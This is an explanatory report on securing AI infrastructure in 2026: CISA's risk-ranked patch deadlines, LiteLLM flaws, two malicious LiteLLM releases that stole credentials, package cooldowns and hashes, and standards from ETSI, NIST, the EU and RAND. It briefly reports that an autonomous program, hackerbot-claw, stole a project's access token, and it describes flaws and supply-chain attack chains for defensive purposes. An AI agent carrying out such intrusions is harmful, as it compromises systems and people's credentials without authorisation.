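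An agency usually gets more time to patch a machine if it takes the machine off the internet, and usually gets less if the vulnerability is newly listed in the KEV. Even before the new timelines became compulsory, CISA had set deadlines of a few days. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* on one such deadline for flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on.

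### Whom the directive binds

BOD 26-04 binds the civilian agencies of the US executive branch. It excludes national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive. The directive binds contractors only if their contracts require compliance, but CISA told agencies to review those contracts. It does not bind other companies, though CISA (2026) recommends its approach to any organisation.

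A company that sells a hosted AI service to federal agencies may have less freedom, because it usually needs certification from FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. FedRAMP (2026) made its own new vulnerability rules compulsory from 7 December 2026 as well, about six months earlier than planned. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 if they follow a corrective plan and FedRAMP notifies the agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke it.

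The FedRAMP rules are stricter than the directive in two respects. A provider must assume that attackers can automate exploitation of a flaw unless it has evidence that they can't. It must also consider whether an attacker could reach the flaw itself over the internet, whereas under the directive only the machine's exposure counts. The second difference matters a good deal for inference engines. A vLLM server on a private network is not publicly exposed, but the gateway in front of it may pass it a video link from a stranger. If a flaw in the video decoder is automatable and allows total control, the directive's table gives 60 days to fix the private server and three to fix a public one, although the stranger can attack both.

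### A LiteLLM flaw on two servers

*Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported on 15 October that the security company Check Point had described two flaws in LiteLLM. One of them, CVE-2026-35029, had been public since 6 April in the CVE Program's *LiteLLM affected by privilege escalation via unrestricted proxy configuration endpoint* (2026), and a fix was already available.

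LiteLLM lets administrators change the gateway's settings while it runs. Before version 1.83.0, it did not check that the person making the change was an administrator. Any user with an account could therefore change the settings, read files on the server, take over an administrator's account and run their own code.

CISA answered on the day the flaw was published that the impact is total, that attackers can't reliably automate the attack and that no exploitation was known. Only the answer on exposure differs between a public server and an isolated cluster.

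| Where LiteLLM runs | Flaw not in KEV | Flaw added to KEV |
|---|---|---|
| Public server | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Isolated cluster | Next scheduled upgrade | 14 days |

On the public server, the vulnerability meets the conditions of exposure and total impact, so the repair is due within 14 days. Counting from publication, the deadline would have been 20 April, almost six months before Palmer's article. No agency missed this deadline, because the directive did not exist yet. On the isolated cluster, the vulnerability meets only the total impact condition, so the repair can wait under the table's rules.

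CISA doesn't explain its answer on automation, but the reason is probably that an attacker needs an account first. An attacker doesn't need one on a gateway whose operator never set a master key, and could script the whole attack. The public server would meet three conditions and need to be patched within three days, while the isolated one would need to be patched within 60.

Waiting for the next upgrade is also hard to defend if the isolated cluster has many users. On a company network with 500 account holders, any of them, or anyone who stole one of their passwords, could take over the gateway and its keys for every paid model service. The directive adapts a method called SSVC. CISA's older guide to SSVC ranks repairs by their impact on the particular organisation, but none of the directive's four questions concerns what the machine is for. A company that isn't bound by the directive could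 add a question about this, which would move the gateway up the list.

The other flaw Palmer reported, CVE-2026-59823, lets an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and so obtain the keys it sends to model providers. An agency judging this flaw without CISA's answers might decide that attacks can't be reliably automated because the attacker needs an account. The impact is harder to classify. Stolen keys are serious, but they give no control over the gateway itself, which suggests "partial", and the deadline on a public server would then be 60 days. If the agency decided that the keys were all the information worth having on that machine, it could answer "total", and the deadline would be 14 days.

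The operator installs one new version to fix both flaws, so the shorter deadline applies. Palmer gives that version as 1.83.9, but an operator who installed exactly 1.83.9 would still have CVE-2026-59822, which LiteLLM fixed only in 1.84.0. According to CyberExperts, this flaw let a stranger with an invented key reach the tools a company had connected to its models through the gateway. It was already in the KEV catalogue when Palmer's article appeared. Looking up the deadline for one flaw at a time is therefore risky. It is safer to list all the known flaws in the installed version, take the shortest deadline, and move to a version that fixes them all.

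### Why rank by risk

The main argument for ranking vulnerabilities is that organisations can't repair them all in time, even when they limit themselves to flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of their KEV flaws, down from 38% the year before, according to figures Tenable reports from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which CISA cited when it issued the directive. The median time to a full repair rose to 43 days.

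These figures cover many organisations that CISA can't give orders to, so they are weak evidence of how well federal agencies obeyed the old directive. They do suggest that a list of exploited flaws is too long for a team to treat every flaw on it as an emergency. If a team will patch only a quarter of the flaws, it matters a great deal which ones it patches, and a single deadline for the whole list doesn't help it choose.

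CISA tried the new method at one large civilian agency. About 1% of the vulnerabilities on its machines fell into the three-day tiers, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. At those rates, an agency with 10,000 vulnerabilities would have about 100 urgent repairs, a manageable number, and could postpone more than 6,000 others. One agency is a small sample, and an AI company that runs many public servers would probably have a larger share of urgent repairs.

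A vulnerability has the same CVSS severity score on a public server as on an isolated one, so ranking by CVSS alone would be simpler but would ignore exposure. A rule of patching critical flaws first would not have put CVE-2026-59822 at the top, because its score of 8.2 is below the critical range.

Patching by risk does not replace scheduled upgrades. It is most useful for deciding which machines can't wait for the next one.

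### Where the ranking goes wrong

The answer on exposure is the easiest to get wrong, because it depends on an accurate inventory and on how each program behaves. The vLLM service whose PyTorch component listened on every network connection would have looked private to its owner. KEV status, automation and impact can combine in eight ways, and exposure changes the deadline in six of them. If a flaw is automatable and allows total control, an operator who wrongly answers "no" allows 60 days for patching instead of three. Testing from outside whether a machine responds takes little effort and can help prevent that mistake.

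KEV status can be out of date. The CVE Program published *LiteLLM* (2026), its entry for CVE-2026-59822, on 8 July, and CISA added the flaw to the catalogue eight weeks later. Attacks may have begun at any point between those dates. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, writes that evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or even years before a KEV listing. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells a rival list, but such delays do occur. LMDeploy's operators had about 13 hours between the advisory and the first attack, so even a listing the next morning would have been too late.

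Operators can partly compensate by treating a flaw as if it were already in the catalogue when it has public attack code or a high EPSS score. The operator of a public LiteLLM server would then have had three days to patch CVE-2026-35029. This approach would not have helped with CVE-2026-59822, which had an EPSS score of 0.52%. According to the legal alert, CISA's guidance also doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before a KEV listing or before a patch exists.

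According to Garrity, CISA had published the necessary automation and impact values for only 45.8% of CVEs when the directive came out. Agencies must judge the rest themselves, and as CVE-2026-59823 shows, two reasonable people could set very different deadlines. VulnCheck offers automated values for 90%. A small operator without such a service could follow FedRAMP and assume the worse value until it has evidence for the better one.

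Ranking flaws one at a time also misses dangerous combinations, as the Triton chain showed. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws in the gateway that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server, a combination scored at 9.9. An operator could rank one of the three low and leave it unpatched until the next upgrade, which would leave that step open to an attacker. Attackers have already tried one of them, CVE-2026-40217, on Zenity's decoys. Penetration testers can find such combinations, and the company can then give each flaw involved the same priority as the whole combination.

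Low-ranked flaws also add up. Suppose an operator postpones 200 flaws, each with an EPSS score of 0.5%. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers somewhere will exploit at least one of them within 30 days is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Most of those attacks would target other people's machines. But an operator who leaves the same flaws unpatched for a year can expect attackers to start using several of them, so operators should check the list again at least every few weeks.

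Finally, a short deadline helps only if the organisation meets it. The median repair in Verizon's data took about three times as long as a 14-day deadline allows and 14 times as long as a three-day one. Federal agencies have missed easier deadlines. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that over 75% of civilian agencies missed the deadline in another CISA directive, on secure settings for cloud services. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that CISA has no power to make agencies comply.

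That directive involved changing settings across whole cloud systems, so its results may not apply to a small number of urgent patches. An agency is more likely to finish on time with 100 emergencies than with 10,000. Cloud providers have a stronger incentive than agencies to meet deadlines, because FedRAMP can revoke the certification they need to keep their federal customers.

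## When the update itself is the attack

A patching deadline improves security only if the new version is safer than the old one. On two days in 2026, the newest version of LiteLLM contained a program that stole passwords and keys.

### Vulnerable and malicious releases

A vulnerable release contains an honest mistake by its developers. It does no harm until somebody exploits the mistake, so the operator should install a fixed version before that happens. An attacker publishes a malicious release under a trusted project's name. It can do harm as soon as a machine installs or runs it, so an operator who hasn't updated yet is better off. Malicious model files work similarly, but the victim usually has to choose the model, whereas a malicious release can arrive through an automatic update.

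Waiting helps only before installation. An operator who has already installed a malicious release has to act quickly, and upgrading is not enough, because the attacker may already have copies of every key on the machine.

### How LiteLLM lost its publishing credentials

LiteLLM publishes its software on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. Its automated build system checked new versions with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack to late February 2026, when an autonomous program called hackerbot-claw stole an access token from the Trivy project. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some access remained. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

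LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the malicious one. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's executives list two other mistakes. Every step of the build ran in the same environment, and the long-lived credentials for publishing releases were stored there, so the malicious scanner could read them.

The attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's server file and ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM. According to Dholakia and Jaffer, the malware searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to other machines), Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to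 models.litellm.cloud, a domain that doesn't belong to the company behind LiteLLM.

### Discovery and harm

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload, a code editor on a laptop at the company FutureSearch automatically installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 because one of the editor's plugins depended on the package. The startup file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched another. FutureSearch (2026) counted about 11,000 processes by 11:09, when the laptop's owner forced a restart. The owner investigated with help from Anthropic's Claude, found the malicious file and reported it to PyPI.

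Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. Dholakia and Jaffer say about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. The programmer Simon Willison reported another count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figure seems more likely, because PyPI runs the index and the shorter period would leave only about ten minutes between the laptop's restart and the quarantine. The maintainers advise checking everything installed up to 16:00 UTC, which covers both possibilities.

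Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, is the best-known victim. It confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Fortune). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, though it is unclear how.

In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed an archive of stolen data and matched it to 2,488 corporate domains. GitGuardian (2026) attributes all of them to the 40-minute LiteLLM compromise, which is almost certainly wrong. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that the attackers had begun collecting data from 2,085 of them before 24 March, during the Trivy stage. At most 103 of the 2,188 were therefore first exposed through LiteLLM. The records don't show which of the stolen data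 the attackers used, but some keys still worked in August. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont found valid keys at an organisation that said it had replaced them.

### The second compromise

In October an attacker compromised LiteLLM again by a different route. On 27 May an employee had accidentally put a file containing the master key to an internal tool in a public repository. The company deleted the file about three hours later but did not revoke the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how that key led to the theft of three tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its source code and runs its release process. On 21 October the attacker used one token to start a release and another to approve it, which defeated the rule that a second person must review each release.

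LiteLLM's own release system then published the malicious version, 1.107.0. It stayed on PyPI for 104 minutes, according to the times in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). In March, the official Docker image, a ready-made container, was safe because it used fixed versions of its components. This time the attacker also replaced the Docker images, including the one labelled "latest".

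Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (The Record) that people downloaded the package about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach.

GitGuardian advises anyone who installed 1.107.0 not to check for it by running Python or pip, Python's package installer, because that could restart the malware. The operator should rebuild the machine from trusted files and revoke its keys from a clean machine. In March the maintainers suggested checking with a pip command, which would have restarted the malware on a machine with 1.82.8.

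### Earlier cases

In December 2022 an attacker targeted the nightly builds of PyTorch, the test versions its developers release every day. The builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, where it remained available for about five days, and pip installed that one instead. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) mentions the theft of SSH keys among the attack's effects.

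In December 2024 an attacker injected commands into the automated build of Ultralytics, the package behind the YOLO image models, and got versions onto PyPI that installed a cryptocurrency miner. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these versions, 8.3.41, and found that the malicious behaviour began only when a program created a model, so importing the package revealed nothing.

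### Fixed versions and recorded hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the hash changes too. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package a project uses, including transitive dependencies. An entry looks like this, with the hash shortened:

```
litellm==1.82.6  --hash=sha256:164a3ef3e19f309e…
```

The installer downloads the file, computes its hash and stops if it doesn't match the hash in the entry. A project with this entry would not have installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. Few projects had such protection. Willison cites a count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which accepted the malicious versions.

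A version number protects users less without a hash. When TeamPCP attacked Trivy, it moved 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy component to malicious code, so users who had chosen an exact label still got the malware. PyPI also used to let maintainers add files to old releases, which an attacker with stolen credentials could have exploited. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old.

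A matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody recorded. If a developer updates the lock file while a malicious version is available, later installs from that lock file will reinstall the malware.

### Short-lived credentials and signed build records

The credentials stolen in March were dangerous partly because they didn't expire. PyPI offers an alternative called Trusted Publishing. The build system proves its identity to PyPI at release time and receives a credential that soon expires, so a thief has very little time to use it. LiteLLM has since adopted this method.

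Trusted Publishing can also produce a signed record, or attestation, of the source code and build process that produced a file. Anyone can check the signature. The March versions had no matching release on GitHub because the attacker had uploaded them directly. If LiteLLM had already been publishing build records, their absence from the March versions would have been a clear warning.

Neither measure stopped the October attack. The attacker controlled the official release process, which obtained its own credentials and, as Cornelißen reports, signed the malicious version. The signature was genuine, but it showed only where the file came from.

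Jandali and colleagues built Preflight to examine what a package does. It finds which of the package's functions a program uses, runs them in an isolated container and compares their behaviour with that of an earlier version. New network connections or access to passwords raise an alarm. Preflight flagged four of the five cases in its main test and none of 100 harmless packages. With a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

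The case Preflight passed was a program that used LiteLLM 1.82.7 without the gateway server. The verdict was right for that program, which never reached the malicious code, but it does not mean the package is safe for other programs. One of the four alarms is doubtful, because two of the three suspicious connections Preflight counted for a package called DurableTask were to the test container's own equipment. Without those two, Preflight's rules would have rated the package "suspicious" instead of "malicious".

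### Private mirrors

A private mirror is a company's own store of approved packages. The company's machines install from the mirror and cannot reach PyPI directly. This setup would have blocked the PyTorch attack if the mirror had held the genuine torchtriton. The mirror also gives the company one place to enforce hashes and look up which machines installed a bad version.

A mirror that copies every new release automatically gives much less protection. It can even prolong an attack by still offering a malicious version after PyPI has withdrawn it, so somebody has to delete withdrawn files from the mirror.

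### Waiting before installing

A waiting period, also called a cooldown, makes the installer ignore any version younger than a set age. By April 2026 pip and most other major package installers supported one. William Woodruff, a security engineer cited by Willison, argues that cooldowns stop most large attacks of this kind and are usually free to set up.

Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied the option to delay updates in Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool. They identified 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects. The most common delay was seven days, used in 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay. Of the 75 adoptions made only for security, 43 followed a warning from a checking tool, so many projects may have used a suggested delay without calculating their own.

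If everyone waited seven days to install updates, an attack that only victims notice might go unnoticed for seven days longer. FutureSearch found the March malware because its laptop had installed the release within minutes. But security researchers also scan new uploads to PyPI, and they can find malware before anyone installs it. The risk of slower detection is a reason to pay for more of that scanning, but it gives an individual company little reason to install new releases immediately.

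### The cost of waiting

Suppose a machine installs the newest LiteLLM once a day at a random time. Taking PyPI's figure of 152 minutes for March and 104 minutes for October, its chance of installing at least one of the malicious releases was

1 − (1 − 152/1440)(1 − 104/1440) ≈ 17%.

A build system that installed the newest version every hour would certainly have installed both, but waiting seven days before installing new versions would have avoided them.

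The same wait is dangerous when the new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Attackers exploited the LMDeploy flaw about 13 hours after its advisory was published. If a fix comes out with the advisory, a seven-day wait leaves a server exposed for about 155 hours after the attacks begin. The table compares different waits, assuming that the operator installs the fix as soon as the wait ends.

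| Wait | LiteLLM, 2026 (withdrawn within hours) | PyTorch, 2022 (withdrawn after about five days) | Time open to a flaw exploited after 13 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not avoided | Not avoided | None |
| 1 day | Avoided | Not avoided | 11 hours |
| 3 days | Avoided | Not avoided | 59 hours |
| 7 days | Avoided | Avoided | 155 hours |

Waiting one day before installing an update is enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks, and waiting six more days protects against malware that takes longer to find. The extra wait adds little risk for a server that strangers can't reach, but may add a lot for a public one.

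The conflict is also less common than the table suggests, because many fixes, like several of vLLM's, are weeks or months old by the time anyone announces the flaw. The fixes for the LiteLLM flaws in the news in October 2026 had also been available for months. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, reported on 14 October that users should patch immediately. An operator who installed the newest version a week later could have got the malicious 1.107.0. Waiting seven days after each release before installing it would have excluded the malware and still let the operator install the fixes.

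### An exception for security fixes

The usual solution is to delay updates by default but install security fixes at once. PyPI therefore recommends combining a cooldown with vulnerability scanning, and notes that Dependabot and Renovate, another update tool, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

An attacker can exploit the exception by presenting a malicious release as a security fix. A sentence in the release notes might persuade a hurried engineer but should not fool a tool that relies on published advisories. However, an attacker who controls a project owner's GitHub account, as happened in October, could try to publish a false advisory too. A simpler method is to wait for a real flaw to make the news and then release a malicious version numbered just above the repaired one, which people who ask for "the latest version" will install.

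Operators can make the exception much narrower. A seven-day wait fits within every deadline in CISA's 2026 directive except the three-day one, and in CISA's trial only about 1% of an agency's vulnerabilities had deadlines that short. With so few exceptions, a person can check each one. That person should confirm that someone outside the project, such as a security company that has examined the repair, describes the same flaw and names the same fixed version. The operator then lifts the wait for that version only, and runs it first on a machine that holds no real keys.

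This takes at least a few hours, and a careful attacker could still get through. Restricting access to the vulnerable service in the meantime protects it without requiring the operator to trust any new code.

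## What current security standards require of AI systems

A company that patches late or never tests its gateway may be taking a foolish risk without breaking any rule. People who say its system "fails current standards" could mean that the company broke a law, a contract, a voluntary standard or one of its own promises.

### What it means to fail a standard

A system fails a standard if, on the date it is judged, the system or the organisation responsible for it does not meet a requirement that applies. Much of the disagreement is about whether a requirement applies, which depends on where the requirement comes from.

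| Source of the requirement | Who can declare a failure | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | A public authority, subject to the courts | A fine, or an order to repair or withdraw the product |
| Contract | The customer, or a court if the supplier disagrees | Damages or a lost contract |
| Voluntary standard | An assessor, usually one the company hired | No certificate, and perhaps lost sales |
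| A developer's own commitment | Usually the developer | Bad publicity |

Voluntary standards can become mandatory for government contractors. The US defence department has often required its contractors to follow voluntary cybersecurity standards from NIST. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the department to consider NIST's AI guidance when it writes a new security requirement for AI suppliers.

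Supervisors can also find fault without a specific rule on AI. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI, with parts on cybersecurity, testing and outside suppliers (OCC, 2026). Examiners could therefore question a bank about an unpatched inference engine even if the bank has broken no AI law.

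### ETSI EN 304 223

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted a general security standard for AI systems, EN 304 223, in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a British code of practice and on guidelines from the UK and US cybersecurity agencies. It covers deployed systems, including generative AI, but is not meant for academics whose systems will not be deployed.

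ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) divides a system's life into five phases and sets out 13 principles, each with several numbered provisions. A provision that contains "shall" is mandatory for anyone who claims to meet the standard, while one with only "should" is advice. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain "shall".

| Phase | Principles | Mandatory provisions | Advisory provisions |
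|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats<br>2. Design for security<br>3. Threat evaluation and risk management<br>4. Human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5. Tracking and protecting assets<br>6. Infrastructure<br>7. Supply chain<br>8. Documentation<br>9. Testing | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with users | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates and patches<br>12. Monitoring | 3 | 5 |
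| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance is the only phase for which the ETSI standard has more recommendations than requirements. For example, operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs, so an operator could meet the standard without ever reading them.

The mandatory provisions cover much of what earlier cases showed to be necessary. Organisations must keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them, and publish a policy for reporting flaws. Developers must release hashes of the model components they share. They must also manage the risk from unneeded functions, such as a model's ability to accept several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. A company that needed only text could have avoided vLLM's video flaw by following this last provision.

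Developers must ensure that everything they release has been through a security assessment, and operators must test a system before they deploy it. Neither rule specifies a minimum length, a method or a penetration test. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills but does not require them. After a major update, developers "should" test again as if they had built a new model, and there is no fixed interval for testing an unchanged system.

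The ETSI standard requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" and operators to pass them on to users, but it sets no deadline. A developer who can't provide an update must have a contingency plan to reduce the risk. The developer must also tell operators about threats it can't resolve, and operators must then tell users. A system with a known, unrepaired flaw can therefore stay in service and meet the standard, as long as the developer has a plan and operators and users have been told. This is sensible for a flaw like the one in LMCache, which had no patch when JFrog disclosed it but which operators could isolate. But ETSI does not define "possible", so a developer could decide that a repair is impossible because it would be expensive, which is a less sensible reason to leave a flaw unrepaired.

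National standards bodies had to adopt EN 304 223 by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any standard that conflicted with it, but this did not make it law. The EU sometimes links a standard to a law, so that a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with that law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, which suggests that EN 304 223 has no such link.

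### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is working on two documents that could eventually play a similar role in the United States. The first is a set of control overlays, which adapt NIST's existing security baselines to particular uses. The baselines list which controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, suit a system of a given importance. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents and AI developers.

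In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast things like machine failures. It is meant for organisations that have already applied the baseline for moderate-impact systems, and it lists possible additions, including continuous monitoring and penetration testing. Requiring penetration testing would be a change, because NIST's ordinary baselines require it only for high-impact systems. The outline covers a model's training, deployment and maintenance but, unlike ETSI's standard, has no phase for the end of the model's life.

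NIST has repeatedly delayed its draft overlay. It first aimed to publish one early in the financial year that began in October 2025, then set a target of the end of June 2026 in its January outline. In May, the NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected to release it that summer, with guidance on agents to follow by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). On 20 October the newest document on the project's page was still the January outline. NIST had renamed the page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to finish all the overlays in 2027.

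The second document, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It is a preliminary draft from December 2025 and covers both the security of AI systems and the use of AI in cyber defence. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) mentions more than 1,400 comments on the draft. NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May, but in November its *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

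Neither document is finished, so a company can't yet fail to comply with either. The overlays will be optional even when final, and organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. A supplier that advertises compliance with NIST's AI overlays in late 2026 can have followed only an outline.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is binding and covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that companies make available on the EU market. This includes an inference server that a company sells for customers to install, but generally not a chatbot that people use only through a website.

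Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and it must fix new ones for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Five years is a long time for software that changes as quickly as vLLM, but a manufacturer could meet the duty if it keeps moving its customers to newer versions.

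The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report came first. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident that affects the product. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) gives the starting date as 11 September 2026 and suggests that the duty may push companies to fix flaws as well as disclose them. ComplexDiscovery quotes the Act's test for exploitation, "reliable evidence", which is much like CISA's test for the KEV catalogue. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the platform for these reports was running by 14 September.

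ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out three steps.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Notification with a first assessment | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
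| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

None of these is a deadline for repairing the vulnerability. The final report is due only after a remedy exists, so a manufacturer that never produces a remedy never has to file the report. Until the rest of the Act applies, a company can comply by promptly reporting an attack on a flaw, even if it does not repair the flaw.

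The first of the two malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026 came in March, before the starting date, so nobody had to report it under the Act. The second came in October, after that date, and was probably a severe incident because attackers had put malicious code into the product. If selling a paid version makes the company behind LiteLLM a manufacturer on the EU market, it had 24 hours from discovering the October release to send a warning.

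National authorities enforce the Act. They can order a company to withdraw a product, and fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Open-source projects under the Act

Much AI infrastructure is open-source software, and the Act's requirements for it depend on who supplies it and why. A volunteer who contributes code to llama.cpp has no duties under the Act, but a company that sells a product containing open-source code is responsible for the whole product. Red Hat, for example, must deal with flaws in the copy of vLLM inside its AI Inference Server and report any it finds to the vLLM project.

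Open-source software stewards fall between the two. They are organisations, such as foundations, that support free software intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM, probably counts as one. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined under the Act.

Stewards must start reporting in December 2027, because their duty is in Article 24, which has no early start date. Article 14, which has applied since 11 September 2026, is about manufacturers. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page is consistent with this, since it includes stewards only "once applicable". ENISA's factsheet can give the impression that stewards had to start earlier, because it describes their duty alongside the manufacturers' duty.

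The Act will therefore do little for an operator who downloads an engine from an unpaid project. In 2026, SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC about several flaws. If they are volunteers, nothing in the Act would make them respond. If an operator instead buys a supported product built on the same engine, its manufacturer will have legal duties.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two cybersecurity requirements. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle and to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure.

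The AI Act's terms "appropriate" and "adequate" leave much of the detail unspecified. A system covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the CRA's more detailed ones. For Article 55, the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Developers who sign it specify the kinds of attacker their defences should stop, including dishonest employees and outsiders who don't work for a state.

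Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it. The European Parliament and the member states backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

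### RAND's five security levels

A thief who copies a model's weights can gain the result of years of work, and no patch can undo the theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the strongest attacker that the defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
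|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

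A checklist like ETSI's covers the security measures an organisation takes, while RAND's levels concern whether those measures work. This is hard to test directly, because an assessor cannot hire 1,000 state hackers to attack a system. The assessor has to infer the level from the defences in place, and RAND lists measures for each level to help with this. In 2024, RAND researchers thought that level 5 was not yet achievable and would need help from national security agencies.

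Developers' own security claims fall well short of RAND's level 5. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security measures in May 2025, it said they should protect weights against most attackers, including organised criminals. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. This is close to level 3 for outsiders but weaker for insiders. Anthropic had changed its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders shortly before it declared that it met the standard, which shows how much freedom a company has when it sets its own standard.

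Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends RAND's security level 2 for models that give substantial help with cyberattacks, and level 4 for those that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, so they are not evidence that Google has reached either level.

Both are the companies' own accounts. RAND does not certify anyone, and outsiders can't easily check the accounts because developers have good reasons to keep their defences secret. An auditor could inspect those defences in confidence and publish only the security level, which would be far better evidence than a company's description of its own security.

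Some commitments have become enforceable. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. Developers can still choose modest commitments, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

### A system that has not changed

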